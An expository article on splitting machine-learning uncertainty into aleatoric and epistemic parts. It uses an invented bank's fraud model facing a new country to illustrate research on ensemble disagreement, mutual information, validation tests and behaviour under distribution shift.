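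Errors in the other direction matter more when fraud is rare. Suppose that one legitimate payment in a thousand gets a fraud label by mistake, perhaps because a customer forgot a purchase and disputed it. In A, this doubles the recorded fraud rate, so half of the recorded frauds are legitimate payments. In B, where real fraud is five times as common, the same mistake accounts for about a sixth of the recorded frauds.

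The bank can't detect any of this from ensemble disagreement, so it needs separate information about its labels. In *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic–Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition*, Mukherjee, Bailleux and colleagues (2026) trained a separate output to predict how much people disagreed when labelling the same text. On restaurant reviews, this output had a correlation of 0.74 with the share of "unknown" labels, compared with 0.35 for a deep ensemble's aleatoric estimate. The gain is unsurprising, since they trained the output on that disagreement, but it shows that label ambiguity can be measured where several people judge the same case. The bank could have two investigators review the same sample of payments. For late chargebacks, a record of how long past chargebacks took to arrive is more useful than a second opinion, because it would allow the bank to train only on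 payments old enough for nearly all of their labels to be final.

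## Checking whether the estimated split is right

The bank can now divide each payment's uncertainty into an aleatoric and an epistemic part, but it can't compare the result with the truth, because each payment happens only once and its probability of fraud can't be observed. The two estimates can add up to the right total even when both are wrong. The bank should look for such errors in country A before it moves the model, because it has plenty of labelled payments there.

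### Systematic errors that look like chance

In the 2026 version of their paper, Jiménez and colleagues distinguish five sources of epistemic uncertainty. Four match the list by Haußmann and colleagues: the training run, the sample, the model family and a change of population. The fifth is estimation bias, a systematic error that can arise even when the model family contains the right answer. It comes from limited data and from regularisation, the constraints that stop a model from fitting chance patterns in its training data.

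For a numerical prediction in an unchanged population, the expected squared error splits into three terms:

expected squared error = σ² + (f − f̄)² + V.

Here σ² is the noise, the variance of the outcome around its true mean f. f̄ is the average prediction over all possible samples and training runs, so (f − f̄)² is the squared bias. V is the variance of the predictions around f̄, which comes partly from the sample and partly from the training run. Only the noise is aleatoric. An ensemble's spread can estimate all or part of V, but not the bias.

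The bias still affects the ensemble's output through the aleatoric estimate. Many networks predict a variance along with the mean, and training fits that variance to the network's errors. The predicted variance has an expected value of σ² + (f − f̂)², where f̂ is the network's own prediction, so the noise estimate includes any error in f̂.

Jiménez and colleagues demonstrate this with artificial data. They draw x between 0 and 1 and set y = sin(1/(5(x + 0.16)³)) plus noise with a standard deviation of x². Below x = 0.4 the curve oscillates quickly and there is little noise, so a correct split would be mostly epistemic. Above 0.4 the curve is smooth and the noise is large, so a correct split would be mostly aleatoric. The deep ensemble smoothed over the oscillations below 0.4, and the resulting errors were included in its noise estimate while its epistemic estimate stayed low. Over the whole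 test set, with 100 training points, its systematic error averaged 0.147 and its epistemic variance 0.007, which corresponds to a typical disagreement of about 0.08 between ensemble members. With 500 points the epistemic variance fell to 0.004, but the systematic error was still 0.100.

The same can happen with the bank's gift-card payments. Suppose the bank records the type of device, which separates a tenth of the payments, with a fraud rate of 91%, from the rest, with a rate of 1%. It regularises so heavily that none of the five models uses the device, and all of them score every gift-card payment at 10%. The true variance of an outcome averages 0.017, but the scores imply a variance of 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.09. The difference of 0.073 is the average squared distance between the score and the true rates. All of it is epistemic, yet the epistemic estimate is zero because the models give identical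 scores. An ordinary calibration check would not reveal the problem, since a tenth of the payments scored at 10% are fraudulent. The bank has to compare scores with outcomes separately for each type of device, on payments held out of training.

Jiménez and colleagues advise treating epistemic estimates as lower bounds, which is reasonable for ensembles, but a Bayesian network can greatly overstate how much its predictions would vary. In their experiment with 100 points, the variance of predictions across fresh datasets and training runs averaged 0.041. The deep ensemble, the bootstrap ensemble and dropout sampling all gave estimates below 0.01, but variational inference gave 0.079, a Markov chain Monte Carlo sampler 2.1 and the Laplace approximation 4.2. Jiménez and colleagues attribute high values of this sort to a failure to learn the underlying function.

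### Estimates that rise and fall together

If the two estimates measured different things, one might expect them to differ from case to case. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, tested this on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They reimplemented nineteen uncertainty methods, twelve of which produce a second-order distribution, so the entropy split applies to them. They started each method from the same type of pretrained network, tuned it, and repeated the training with five random seeds.

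For all twelve methods, the rank correlation between the aleatoric and epistemic estimates across the images was between 0.78 and 0.99. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, it was at least 0.88 for eleven of the twelve. Some correlation is unavoidable because ambiguous images are also underrepresented in ImageNet's training data, but Mucsányi and colleagues estimate that this accounts for a correlation of no more than 0.45. They conclude that the formulas fail to separate the two kinds of uncertainty.

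Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, object that a high correlation between estimated epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty may be correct. A model often makes its largest errors on ambiguous cases, so the true values can rise together. On CIFAR-10H, which adds about fifty human labels to each CIFAR-10 test image, they found a correlation of 0.87 between the true values. On eight other image collections, the highest correlation was 0.62. These results don't refute the limit of 0.45 for ImageNet, because they come from different data, but they show that no single correlation threshold separates good estimates from bad ones.

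In fraud data, estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty are almost certain to be highly correlated. Suppose the invented bank has 10,000 payments at each of three merchant types, with fraud rates of 0.1%, 1% and 10%. For a merchant type with fraud rate p, the aleatoric variance of an outcome is p(1 − p), and the epistemic variance of the estimated rate is p(1 − p)/10,000. Both variances increase with the fraud rate across the three types, so their rank correlation is exactly 1 even though both are correct.

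A better check is to compare payments that have similar scores but different amounts of training data. Phone resellers and gift-card shops both have an observed rate of 10%, but the epistemic variance should be a thousand times larger for phone resellers because they have much less training data. If the ensemble gives both groups similar epistemic estimates, those estimates don't reflect the difference in data.

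A low correlation between two estimates doesn't validate them either, since random numbers would also be uncorrelated with the aleatoric estimate. Mucsányi and colleagues found a pair with a correlation of only 0.15. One estimate was an ordinary network's uncertainty, and the other came from the Mahalanobis method, which measures how far an image lies from the training images in the network's internal representation. The Mahalanobis method was the best at recognising corrupted images, but it was also the only method trained on corruptions of the severity used in the test, and its lead disappeared at the next severity level.

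### What a small ensemble cannot report

Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition*, point out that a finite ensemble cannot produce every combination of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. If five models are each completely certain, the aleatoric estimate is zero and the epistemic estimate depends only on how many of them predict fraud, so it can only be 0, 0.500 or 0.673 nats.

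For a given total uncertainty below a certain level, the epistemic part is largest when all but one of the models are completely certain. Christensen and colleagues prove this for two outcomes, which includes the fraud case, and conjecture that it holds for more. The impossible combinations of aleatoric and epistemic estimates all have an aleatoric estimate below ln 2 divided by the number of models, which is 0.139 nats for five models.

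Most payments fall in that range. For example, a payment might have an average score of 0.1%, the fraud rate in A. With five models, the scores differ most when four are 0% and the fifth is 0.5%. The total uncertainty is then 0.0079 nats, of which 0.0063 is aleatoric and 0.0016 epistemic. So with five models, no more than about 20% of such a payment's uncertainty can be attributed to lack of knowledge, however little the bank knows about it. With ten models the limit is 29%, and it takes about fifty to raise it to half. If the bank used five models and sent payments to an investigator only when more than half of their uncertainty was epistemic, it would never send one with an average score this low.

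Small ensembles also underestimate mutual information on average, because the average of a few models lies closer to those models than the average of many would. Christensen and colleagues reduce this error with the jackknife. They recalculate the epistemic estimate with each of the N models left out, then multiply the original estimate by N and subtract N − 1 times the average of the recalculated ones. For the earlier payment that five models scored from 2% to 80%, this raises the epistemic estimate from 0.248 to 0.309 nats without scoring the payment again. The correction is less reliable when there are few models and their scores are close to 0 or 1, as fraud scores usually are. It also can't restore uncertainty that is missing because the models share the same data.

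Epistemic estimates can also shrink as networks grow. Christensen and colleagues trained networks with 4 million to 41 million parameters on CIFAR-10 and on handwritten digits, leaving out three of the ten classes to serve as unfamiliar inputs. The larger networks were more accurate and better at identifying the missing classes as unfamiliar. But their aleatoric and epistemic estimates were both lower, and the epistemic share of the total dropped to about 20% for the largest network. The aleatoric estimate was often better than the epistemic one for telling the missing classes from the familiar ones.

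Part of the explanation is that larger networks make more confident predictions, which puts more cases in the range where the epistemic part has to be small. Christensen and colleagues think there is more to it, and cite a proposal by Kirsch (2025) that a large network averages over many smaller models inside itself, so the predictions of separate networks differ less. If the bank replaces its fraud model with a larger one trained on the same payments, a lower epistemic estimate therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the new model has learned more about fraud.

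### Conflict and ignorance are different

In *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2023) criticize the entropy split on more basic grounds. They take an axiomatic approach, asking what properties a good measure should have and whether conditional entropy and mutual information have them. They identify incoherencies in using conditional entropy to measure aleatoric uncertainty and mutual information to measure epistemic uncertainty.

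Mutual information, the estimate of epistemic uncertainty used here, is highest when confident models conflict and much lower under complete ignorance. Wallet top-ups, which never occur in A's data, are an example. Under a prior that treats every fraud rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely, the total uncertainty is 0.693 nats, the maximum. The average entropy over those rates is exactly 0.5 nats, so the split treats 72% of the uncertainty as aleatoric and only 28%, or 0.193 nats, as epistemic, although the bank knows nothing about top-ups. If instead half the models predict that top-ups are always fraudulent and half predict that they never are, the epistemic estimate is 0.693 nats, even though these models rule out every rate in between.

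The 0.5 nats is an average over the fraud rates the bank considers possible, not a measurement of how random top-ups are. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues, 2025) describes this average as only an estimate, possibly a very inaccurate one, of the uncertainty that would remain after unlimited data. If the true fraud rate for top-ups were 0.5%, the remaining uncertainty would be 0.031 nats, a sixteenth of the estimate.

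Mutual information also changes when the same disagreement occurs at a different level of risk. Five scores spaced one percentage point apart give 0.0005 nats if they run from 28% to 32%, and 0.0037 nats if they run from 1% to 5%. People who think equal differences in probability should count equally may prefer label-wise variance. Bickford Smith and colleagues list it among the alternatives and credit it to Sale and colleagues. It applies the variance split to each class separately, treating the outcome as "this class or not", and adds the results. With two classes, this is twice the variance split from the previous section, whose epistemic part is 0.0002 for both sets of scores.

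Variance doesn't solve the problem with wallet top-ups, though. The flat prior gives a total variance of 0.25, of which 0.167 is aleatoric and 0.083 epistemic, so two thirds of the uncertainty still counts as chance. The bank therefore has to count its examples of each kind of payment to find the kinds it has no data on, because neither formula reliably identifies them.

### The dispute over the distinction itself

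In *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy*, Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025) argue that popular definitions of the two categories contradict each other, and propose replacing the categories with a spectrum of uncertainties, each tied to a practical task. Two such definitions conflict in the top-up example, where epistemic uncertainty is highest for the ensemble split between "always" and "never" if it means disagreement among models, but highest under the flat prior if it means having no evidence.

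Researchers want to know how uncertain a model is, how far more data would reduce that uncertainty, how accurate the model is and how much the outcomes vary. Bickford Smith and colleagues argue that the terms "epistemic" and "aleatoric" are too few to name all these quantities. Papers often use one estimate for several of them. For example, Kendall and Gal say that aleatoric uncertainty does not increase on unfamiliar data, which Bickford Smith and colleagues call misleading. The outcomes may be no more random there, but a model's estimate of aleatoric uncertainty can still rise, as it did in Kendall and Gal's own object-naming test.

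Their alternative starts from a decision and the losses it could lead to. Uncertainty is the lowest loss the decision-maker can expect under current beliefs, and the reducible part is how much new information is expected to lower that loss. Uncertainty defined this way equals the variance for squared error and the entropy for log loss.

A bank can also measure in money how much the disagreement between its models matters. Suppose that approving a fraud costs 100 euros and declining an honest payment costs 5. If five models give a payment an average score of 30%, the bank should decline it, at an expected cost of 0.70 × 5 = 3.50 euros. If the individual scores are 2%, 5%, 10%, 53% and 80%, the best decision under each model would cost 2.00, 4.75, 4.50, 2.35 and 1.00 euros, an average of 2.92. Finding out which model is right would therefore save an average of 0.58 euros. It would save nothing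 if all five models gave 30%, or if their scores ranged from 28% to 32%, because the bank would decline whichever model was right.

In a 2026 position paper, Sale and colleagues defend the distinction as meaningful and indispensable and, as Alamri and colleagues summarise it, attribute the problems to the limitations of current mathematical frameworks. Alamri and colleagues take a position between the two camps. They derive the competing measures from different loss functions and conclude that the disagreement between entropy and variance comes from their different losses and is not a contradiction.

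The dispute predates deep learning. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023), written from a statistician's point of view, cites Hora's 1996 argument that a clear and unique separation of epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty is often impossible. It adds that whether an uncertainty can be reduced depends heavily on what counts as knowledge.

The critics are right that the same estimate cannot show whether more data would help, whether the score is accurate and whether the bank should decide differently. But this does not refute a definition of the two uncertainties that fixes the features and the population. Phone resellers in A have some true fraud rate, and 20 payments are too few to know it well, even if no ensemble's estimate reflects this.

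### Other tasks do not validate the estimate

Researchers seldom know the true probabilities, so they usually test an epistemic estimate on practical tasks. They check whether it is higher on unfamiliar inputs, whether it picks out useful cases to label, or whether a model makes fewer errors when it abstains on uncertain cases. Paplhám and colleagues argue that the first two tasks favor quantities other than the one most epistemic estimates are meant to measure.

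Regret is the expected extra loss from using the model's prediction instead of the best prediction possible with the true probabilities. *Epistemic Reject Option Prediction* (2025) proposes a model that abstains when its conditional regret is high, and treats this regret as the measure of epistemic uncertainty. If the loss is the log loss and the model follows Bayes' rule, the expected regret equals the mutual information.

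The best possible score for spotting unfamiliar inputs is the ratio of how common an input is in the unfamiliar data to how common it is in the home data. This ratio does not depend on outcomes. It is infinite for wallet top-ups in B, which never occur in the home data, even if the model happens to predict their fraud rate correctly. If phone resellers are equally common in both countries, their ratio is 1, even if the model's predicted fraud rate for them is off by 20 percentage points.

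The best score for choosing which cases to label is how much one more label would reduce the retrained model's error over the whole population. A large regret on a very rare type of payment may hardly affect that error.

Paplhám and colleagues then compared fourteen methods on images that many people had labelled, and treated the distribution of those labels as the true probabilities. They ranked the methods by how well they identified regret and by how well they did each of the other tasks. The table gives the rank correlation between the regret ranking and each of the others. Where it gives two numbers, the first is for unfamiliar images that resemble the home data and the second is for images that differ more.

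| Images | Spotting unfamiliar inputs | Choosing cases to label | Abstaining to reduce errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H | 0.18 / 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.96 |
| Eight collections with several labels per image (median of those with a stable ranking) | 0.21 | −0.06 | 0.81 |
| Faces with guesses of the person's age | 0.64 / 0.47 | −0.08 | 0.92 |

Two random seeds of the regret test on CIFAR-10H ranked the methods almost identically (correlation 0.93), so unstable rankings don't explain the low correlations. Even the true regret was a poor guide to labelling. On the seven of eight collections large enough for this test, it did about as well as a random choice or worse. On the faces it beat a random choice, but standard scores generally did better.

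Paplhám and colleagues explain that abstention looks like a much better test because of their data. To reduce errors, a model should abstain where its total expected loss is highest, and on most of these images, total loss and regret rank the cases almost identically. When they trained the networks on the full distributions of human labels, more of the remaining loss became aleatoric, and the correlation between the two rankings fell to 0.25 on one collection of tree photographs. The rankings could also differ for fraud. A bank that abstains on gift-card payments will avoid many errors, even though their 10% risk is almost entirely aleatoric and the bank already knows it precisely.

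The bank can check its estimates with a simulation, because it can't repeat a real card payment fifty times to find its true probability of fraud. Disagreement between two investigators doesn't give that probability either, because it concerns the payment's label. For the simulation, the bank fits a detailed model to A's payments, treats that model's probabilities as the truth, and draws artificial fraud labels from them. It then trains its usual ensemble on these labels and compares the epistemic estimates with the regret, which it can now calculate. The result is informative only if the simulated fraud is about as complicated as real fraud, because if the simulator is too simple, the ensemble will have little bias for its epistemic estimates to miss.

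### Four tests on data from the home region

The bank can also alter its home data in known ways and check whether the two estimates change as their definitions require. The table gives the expected results for the 20,000 gift-card payments, assuming a model that estimates a separate rate for each type of payment. For such a model, the mutual information for a rate estimated from n payments is about 1/(2n), or 0.000025 nats when n is 20,000.

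| Change | Expected aleatoric estimate | Expected epistemic estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Flip 20% of the labels at random | Rises from 0.325 to 0.573 nats | Stays at about 0.000025 nats |
| Keep a random quarter of the payments | Stays at 0.325 nats | Rises fourfold, to 0.0001 nats |
| Remove the device from the features | Rises from 0.081 to 0.325 nats | Falls by half, from 0.00005 to 0.000025 nats |
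| Retrain on resampled payments as well as with new seeds | Stays the same on average | Resampling gives a spread of about 0.2 percentage points; seeds alone may give less |

**Adding label noise.** Flipping a fifth of the labels raises the recorded fraud rate from 10% to 26%. The added uncertainty about the recorded label is aleatoric, because more data labelled the same way would not remove it. A random forest with pure leaves will wrongly classify it as epistemic. Noisier labels also make a rate harder to estimate, so even a correct epistemic estimate roughly doubles when measured as variance. The test is therefore easier to read in nats. The bank should flip labels only within a merchant type where fraud is common, because flipping 1% of all legitimate payments in A would create ten false frauds for every real one.

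**Shrinking the sample.** The epistemic estimate should clearly go up when the sample shrinks, though by less than fourfold if the model borrows information from similar merchants. If it doesn't, the ensemble is probably measuring only differences between training runs. If the aleatoric estimate rises instead, the smaller sample has probably increased the bias, which the model is counting as noise. Passing the test doesn't rule out bias in the full sample. In the experiment by Jiménez and colleagues, the epistemic estimate fell as the sample grew from 50 to 500 points, even where the predictions remained systematically wrong.

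**Removing a feature** can reveal the over-regularised model described earlier. Its five members ignore the device, so their aleatoric estimate is 0.325 nats with or without it. The estimate would also stay the same if the device carried no information, so the bank should compare fraud rates across devices in held-out data. If those rates are 91% and 1% and removing the device still doesn't change the estimate, the model is failing to use the feature.

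**Resampling and reseeding.** The bank draws, for example, 20 bootstrap samples from its payments and trains ten models with different seeds on each, 200 in all. For each type of payment, it calculates the variance of the scores within each sample and averages these variances to get the part due to the seeds. To get the part due to the data, it averages the ten scores within each sample, calculates the variance of the 20 averages, and subtracts a tenth of the seed variance, which remains after the averaging. Frauds on one stolen card are not independent, so the bank should resample whole cards, with all their payments, or it will understate the data part.

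Jiménez and colleagues used a similar design on New York taxi journeys. They divided 1.2 million journeys into 100 separate subsets and trained five networks on each to predict journey time. The total variance of the predictions averaged 0.0129, of which 0.0096 came from the random seeds. A deep ensemble trained on about as many journeys as one subset gave a variance of 0.0083, which is close to the variance from the seeds but only about two thirds of the total.

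Separate subsets avoid the bootstrap's reuse of the same cases, but each model is trained on less data. If the bank divided its gift-card payments into ten subsets of 2,000, the estimated rates would vary by about 0.7 percentage points, and it would have to divide that spread by the square root of ten to get the 0.2 points that apply to the full data. The 20 phone-reseller payments are too few to divide this way. For them, bootstrap samples should give a spread of roughly 6.7 points, while retraining with new seeds may give almost none.

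The number of models limits how precisely the bank can measure any of these results. If the scores follow a bell curve, a variance calculated from five models has a relative standard error of about 70%, so even a fourfold change could be hard to detect. With 20 models, the error is about 32%. If the scores for phone resellers then have a spread of one point across seeds and seven points across resampled data, the bank should use the ensemble trained on resampled data.

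## Whether uncertainty estimates warn of an unfamiliar region

An ensemble can pass all four of those tests on payments from country A and still give no warning when it scores payments from country B. One reason is that A's data may contain no information about what differs in B, however many payments the bank collects. Another is that the models in an ensemble can agree even when the bank knows very little. Young proves a version of each claim and tests both in small experiments.

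### A hidden factor that home data never reveal

Young's construction has a home region, a new region and a hidden factor J, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. All training cases come from the home region, where every label is a fair coin flip whatever the value of J. The task is to predict one label in the new region, where a label equals J with probability 1 − ε and ε is the rate of label noise.

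In the example of the invented bank, J could be 1 if criminals in B have found a way to turn wallet top-ups into cash, and 0 if they haven't. If ε is 10%, nine in ten top-ups are fraudulent when J is 1, and one in ten when J is 0. These rates are far higher than real card fraud rates, but they keep the arithmetic simple. A's data contain no top-ups, and the payments they do contain look the same whether J is 1 or 0.

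Any particular sequence of n home labels has probability 1/2ⁿ whether J is 0 or 1. By Bayes' rule, the probability that J is 1 therefore stays at one half, however large n is. Home labels could improve a prediction for the new region only by changing that probability, so the prediction also stays at 50%.

The entropy of a 50% prediction is 0.693 nats. Label noise accounts for H(0.1) = 0.325 nats of this, which is aleatoric because it would remain even if J were known. The other 0.368 nats are epistemic, and no amount of home data changes them.

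A single labelled top-up from B greatly reduces the epistemic part. If the top-up is fraudulent, the probability that J is 1 rises to 0.9, and the predicted probability of fraud for the next top-up becomes 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. The epistemic part is then H(0.82) − H(0.1) = 0.146 nats, and a legitimate top-up would reduce it by the same amount. Young proves that the average epistemic part after k labelled cases is at most ρᵏ, where ρ = 2√(ε(1 − ε)) measures how similar the label distributions are under the two values of J. Here ρ is 0.6, so the bound after ten cases is about 0.006 nats, and the exact average is about 0.0008.

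Real regions usually overlap a little, and Young covers this case too. Suppose a share η of home cases are of the kind found in the new region. If nη(1 − 2ε)² is at most one half, the epistemic uncertainty averages at least a quarter of its starting value. If one home payment in a million is a top-up that follows the same J, this guarantee holds for up to about 780,000 home payments. The guarantee is cautious, since a sample of that size contains no top-up 46% of the time and the exact average is about 0.23 nats, more than 60% of the starting value. Young's upper bound falls to 0.006 nats with ten labelled top-ups from B, but takes about 13 million home payments to fall that far.

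### Three parts instead of two

Young uses this construction to argue that two common statements about epistemic uncertainty contradict each other. The first is that it equals the mutual information between the outcome and the unknown truth. The second is that it is the part of the uncertainty that vanishes with more training data. Without label noise, the mutual information in the new region is 0.693 nats, so by the first statement all of the uncertainty is epistemic. More training data from the home region would remove none of it, so by the second statement it must be aleatoric, even though a single label from the new region would remove all of it.

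Young's solution is to say which data a person could collect, and to divide uncertainty into three parts accordingly.

| Part | What reduces it | Amount in the construction with 10% noise | Example from the invented bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aleatoric | No data, for a fixed set of features | 0.325 nats | Which one in ten gift-card payments is fraudulent |
| Sample-reducible epistemic | More data from the home region | 0 | The fraud rate at phone resellers in A |
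| Mechanism-reducible epistemic | Only data from elsewhere | 0.368 nats | The fraud rate for wallet top-ups in B |

Mechanism-reducible uncertainty can remain even with a large sample from the home region. If the bank doesn't record which device customers use, it can't learn how often people in region B use risky devices, even from 20,000 gift-card payments in region A.

Home data can even increase this part of the uncertainty. Young shows that the value of a new observation is the information it gives about the hidden factor, minus the information it would give to someone who already knew the outcome to be predicted. For home data the first quantity is zero, so the value can't be positive, and in the coin-flip construction it is zero. Young's second example uses smooth curves, with two hypotheses that agree throughout the home range but differ in how strongly the curve varies outside it.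 The epistemic uncertainty at a point just outside the range rose from 0.0115 nats with 2 home observations to 0.0145 with 32, because the extra observations made the two hypotheses' predictions easier to tell apart without giving evidence about which hypothesis was right. At a point farther out, the change was too small to measure. Since the harm is tiny, a bank can in practice treat such data as useless for this purpose rather than harmful.

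### Why models can agree about something nobody knows

In an ensemble that correctly represented the bank's ignorance about top-ups, half the models would score them at 10% and the other half at 90%. The average would be 50% and the disagreement 0.368 nats. Ordinary training doesn't produce such an ensemble, because log loss penalizes confident mistakes, so a model without information about J does best by predicting 50%. If every model learns to predict 50%, the disagreement falls to zero.

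Young trained ensembles of eight small networks on a stream of artificial tasks with 10% noise, each task with its own J. Each network received twelve labels from the home region and had to predict one from the new region. The true epistemic uncertainty was 0.368 nats throughout, but the networks' disagreement averaged 0.231 nats after 10 training steps and only 0.00035 after 30,000. The early disagreement reflected only the networks' random starting points, so it wasn't a better estimate.

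These networks learned from many tasks that included labels from the new region, much as TabPFN learns from artificial tables. A bank usually trains its ensemble once, on one dataset, and then the opposite problem can occur. Young analyses a linear model with 60 weights and only 20 training cases. Training can't determine all the weights, and the undetermined part keeps its random starting value. The variance of the ensemble's predictions for a new case is α²L, where α is the scale of the random starting weights and L measures how much of the new case the training data leave undetermined. If the true weights vary with scale τ, the correct epistemic variance is τ²L. Setting α to a tenth of τ therefore gives 1% of the correct variance, and setting it to ten times τ gives 100 times the correct variance. In ensembles of 256 models, the measured variance differed from the formula by a median of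 1.9%.

Suppose the bank's model has a separate weight for wallet top-ups. No payment in A is a top-up, so training never changes this weight. Five models with different random starts will disagree about top-ups, which is a useful warning, but the size of the disagreement depends on α. If the bank also uses weight decay, which pulls all weights towards zero during training, the top-up weight shrinks to zero in every model and the disagreement it caused disappears, even though none of the models was trained on a top-up.

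### How much the theorems settle

Young's paper is a single-author preprint, and its constructions are simplified. The hidden factor leaves no trace in the home data, whereas two real countries may share criminal gangs, card networks and online shops. If they do, home payments will carry some information about the new region, and the strict result won't apply. The result on overlap covers home data that include a few cases of the new kind, but not a factor that weakly influences every home payment.

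Young also proposes a statistical test of the assumption that home data carry no information about the hidden factor. If the assumption holds, more home data can't lower the epistemic uncertainty, so a significant fall refutes the assumption. The test was correct in all twenty runs on artificial data, and the assumption held in ten of them. But the test needs a known prior to calculate the epistemic uncertainty, and a fraud team doesn't have one. The team could use ensemble disagreement instead, but Young criticises that estimator. Finding no significant fall also doesn't prove that home data are useless, because the uncertainty may be falling too slowly to detect.

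Young argues that people build and test methods as if epistemic uncertainty were whatever more training data would remove. Young accepts that nobody literally defines it that way, and that most practitioners, if asked, would probably say that some data could reduce it in principle. But some systems respond to high epistemic uncertainty by collecting more cases from the same source. Some papers validate an estimate by showing that it shrinks as the dataset grows, as Kendall and Gal did. In one evidential method, by Amini and colleagues (2020), the formula itself makes the estimate shrink as the dataset grows.

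The reply is convincing for those systems, but it doesn't affect Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen's older engineering definition, because that definition counts collecting payments in B as a way to reduce the uncertainty. Young's proof is most useful as a warning that a high epistemic estimate doesn't show where to collect the next data.

### What happens to the estimates when the data change

The theorems don't show how a typical ensemble behaves in a new region. Haußmann and colleagues note that this depends on the method, since most methods are calibrated only for an unchanged population.

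Once the bank has trained its models, their scores and their disagreement depend only on the recorded features. If a gift-card payment in B has the same features as one in A, it gets the same score and the same epistemic estimate, even if such payments are more often fraudulent in B. An estimate of this kind therefore cannot detect a concept shift among familiar-looking payments, though it may detect unfamiliar inputs.

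In the best-known early measurements, Ovadia and colleagues (2019) tested classifiers on inputs artificially corrupted to increasing degrees. Gillis and Trappenberg regard this benchmark as the standard demonstration that ensembles deteriorate most gradually, and add that good calibration on home data only weakly predicts behaviour under shift. The benchmark also tested temperature scaling, which divides a model's raw scores by a number fitted on held-out home data. *Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) summarises the benchmark as showing that this method works well on home data but often fails under even moderate shift.

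*Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) compared twelve methods on seven tabular datasets, including ones on concrete strength and power plant output. Each method had to give intervals that contain the true value 95% of the time. In the mild shift, the new cases came mostly from one end of the range but still overlapped with the training data. In the hard shift, five datasets had new cases entirely outside the training range, and the other two had familiar-looking inputs whose relation to the outcome had changed.

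| Method, as tested by Lawal and colleagues | Coverage at home | Coverage, mild shift | Coverage, hard shift | Interval width, hard shift (share of outcome range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| Dropout sampling | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.65 | 0.31 |
| Gaussian process | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| Random forest for quantiles | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.55 | 0.26 |
| Boosted trees for quantiles | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
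| Intervals of fixed width, calibrated on held-out home cases | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.48 | 0.22 |

Even under the mild shift, the deep ensemble covered 91% of cases overall but only 81% in its worst subgroup. On three of the datasets, the subgroups were ranges of the variable that shifted, so the worst subgroup was the range farthest from the training data.

### When disagreement rises

The deep ensemble's intervals widened under the hard shift, but not enough to maintain coverage. They were generally wider where its errors were larger, with a median rank correlation of 0.65 across the datasets. Lawal and colleagues suggest that rescaling the intervals with labels from the new region could restore coverage and keep this ranking. They didn't test whether rescaling them with data from the home region would do the same.

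Physicists found a similar pattern when they applied a model of one fusion device to another. In *Physics Attention Transformer Surrogate for Rapid Vertical Instability Growth Rate Prediction* (2026), the disagreement among five networks rose with distance from the training data, with a rank correlation of 0.73. The average error was 3.1 per second in the quarter of cases with the least disagreement and 18.3 per second in the quarter with the most. The intervals were still too narrow for the most extreme cases. A bank could use disagreement like this to decide which payments to examine first, but not to calculate how many of its scores are wrong.

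Uncertainty estimates detect small shifts less reliably. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026) reports on models trained to simulate fastback car bodies and then tested on estate cars and notchbacks. A Gaussian process gave a higher epistemic estimate for an estate car than for a fastback 68% of the time. For notchbacks, which resemble fastbacks more closely, it did so 45% of the time, no better than chance. For all three methods compared, error on the new shapes grew faster than estimated uncertainty.

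Disagreement can also rise while the aleatoric estimate falls. *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (2025) examines deep ensembles that forecast El Niño, the periodic warming of the Pacific. Under simulated climate change, disagreement among the ensemble members increased. For forecasts more than six months ahead, the aleatoric estimate decreased even though the forecasts got worse. Because the two changes partly cancel, a bank that monitors only total uncertainty could miss such a shift. It should record the two estimates separately.

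### When models are confidently wrong

Tree-based models have a particular weakness outside the training range, because a tree gives every case beyond its last split the same prediction and the same estimate of the spread. Lawal and colleagues trained models on buildings with up to 25% glazing and tested them on buildings with 40%. The forest predicted an average heating load of 22.8 kWh per square metre, the value it had learned at 25%, while the true average was 25.4. Its intervals contained the true value for only 2% of the buildings. If the bank uses boosted trees and customers in B make payments larger than any in A, each tree will treat those payments like A's largest ones, so the trees' disagreement will stop growing once payments exceed A's largest.

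Gaussian processes err in the opposite direction, giving intervals that are too wide. Their intervals widen away from the data by an amount that depends on how smooth the true function is assumed to be. With the default assumption, one Gaussian process covered every case in a ship-turbine dataset by giving intervals twice as wide as the whole range of outcomes.

A changed relation between inputs and outcome did less damage in this benchmark than inputs outside the training range. Coverage averaged 81% on the two datasets with a changed relation and 46% on the other five. But the changed relation was harder to detect. One of the twelve methods compares new inputs with the home data and declines to answer when too few home cases are similar. It declined 98% of the cases outside the training range, but only 37% and 68% on the two datasets with a changed relation. One of these two datasets came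 from an air-quality sensor, and models trained on its readings up to the end of November were tested on its winter readings. On any single feature, at most 1.6% of the winter readings lay outside the training range. In one run that Lawal and colleagues followed month by month, the deep ensemble's coverage was between 77% and 84% from December to March, and a check on the earlier months gave no sign of this.

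Lehmann and colleagues found a more extreme failure with satellite images. They tested 16 encoders (networks that turn an image into a list of numbers), each with a simple classifier on top, and then added simulated cloud to the images. Under the heaviest cloud, average accuracy fell to 15%, but the models stayed so confident that a rule to abstain at low confidence rejected almost nothing. On two collections of ordinary colour images, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was about 0.02 without cloud. Under severe simulated cloud, it rose to 0.25 for encoders trained on everyday photographs and 0.44 for those trained on satellite images.

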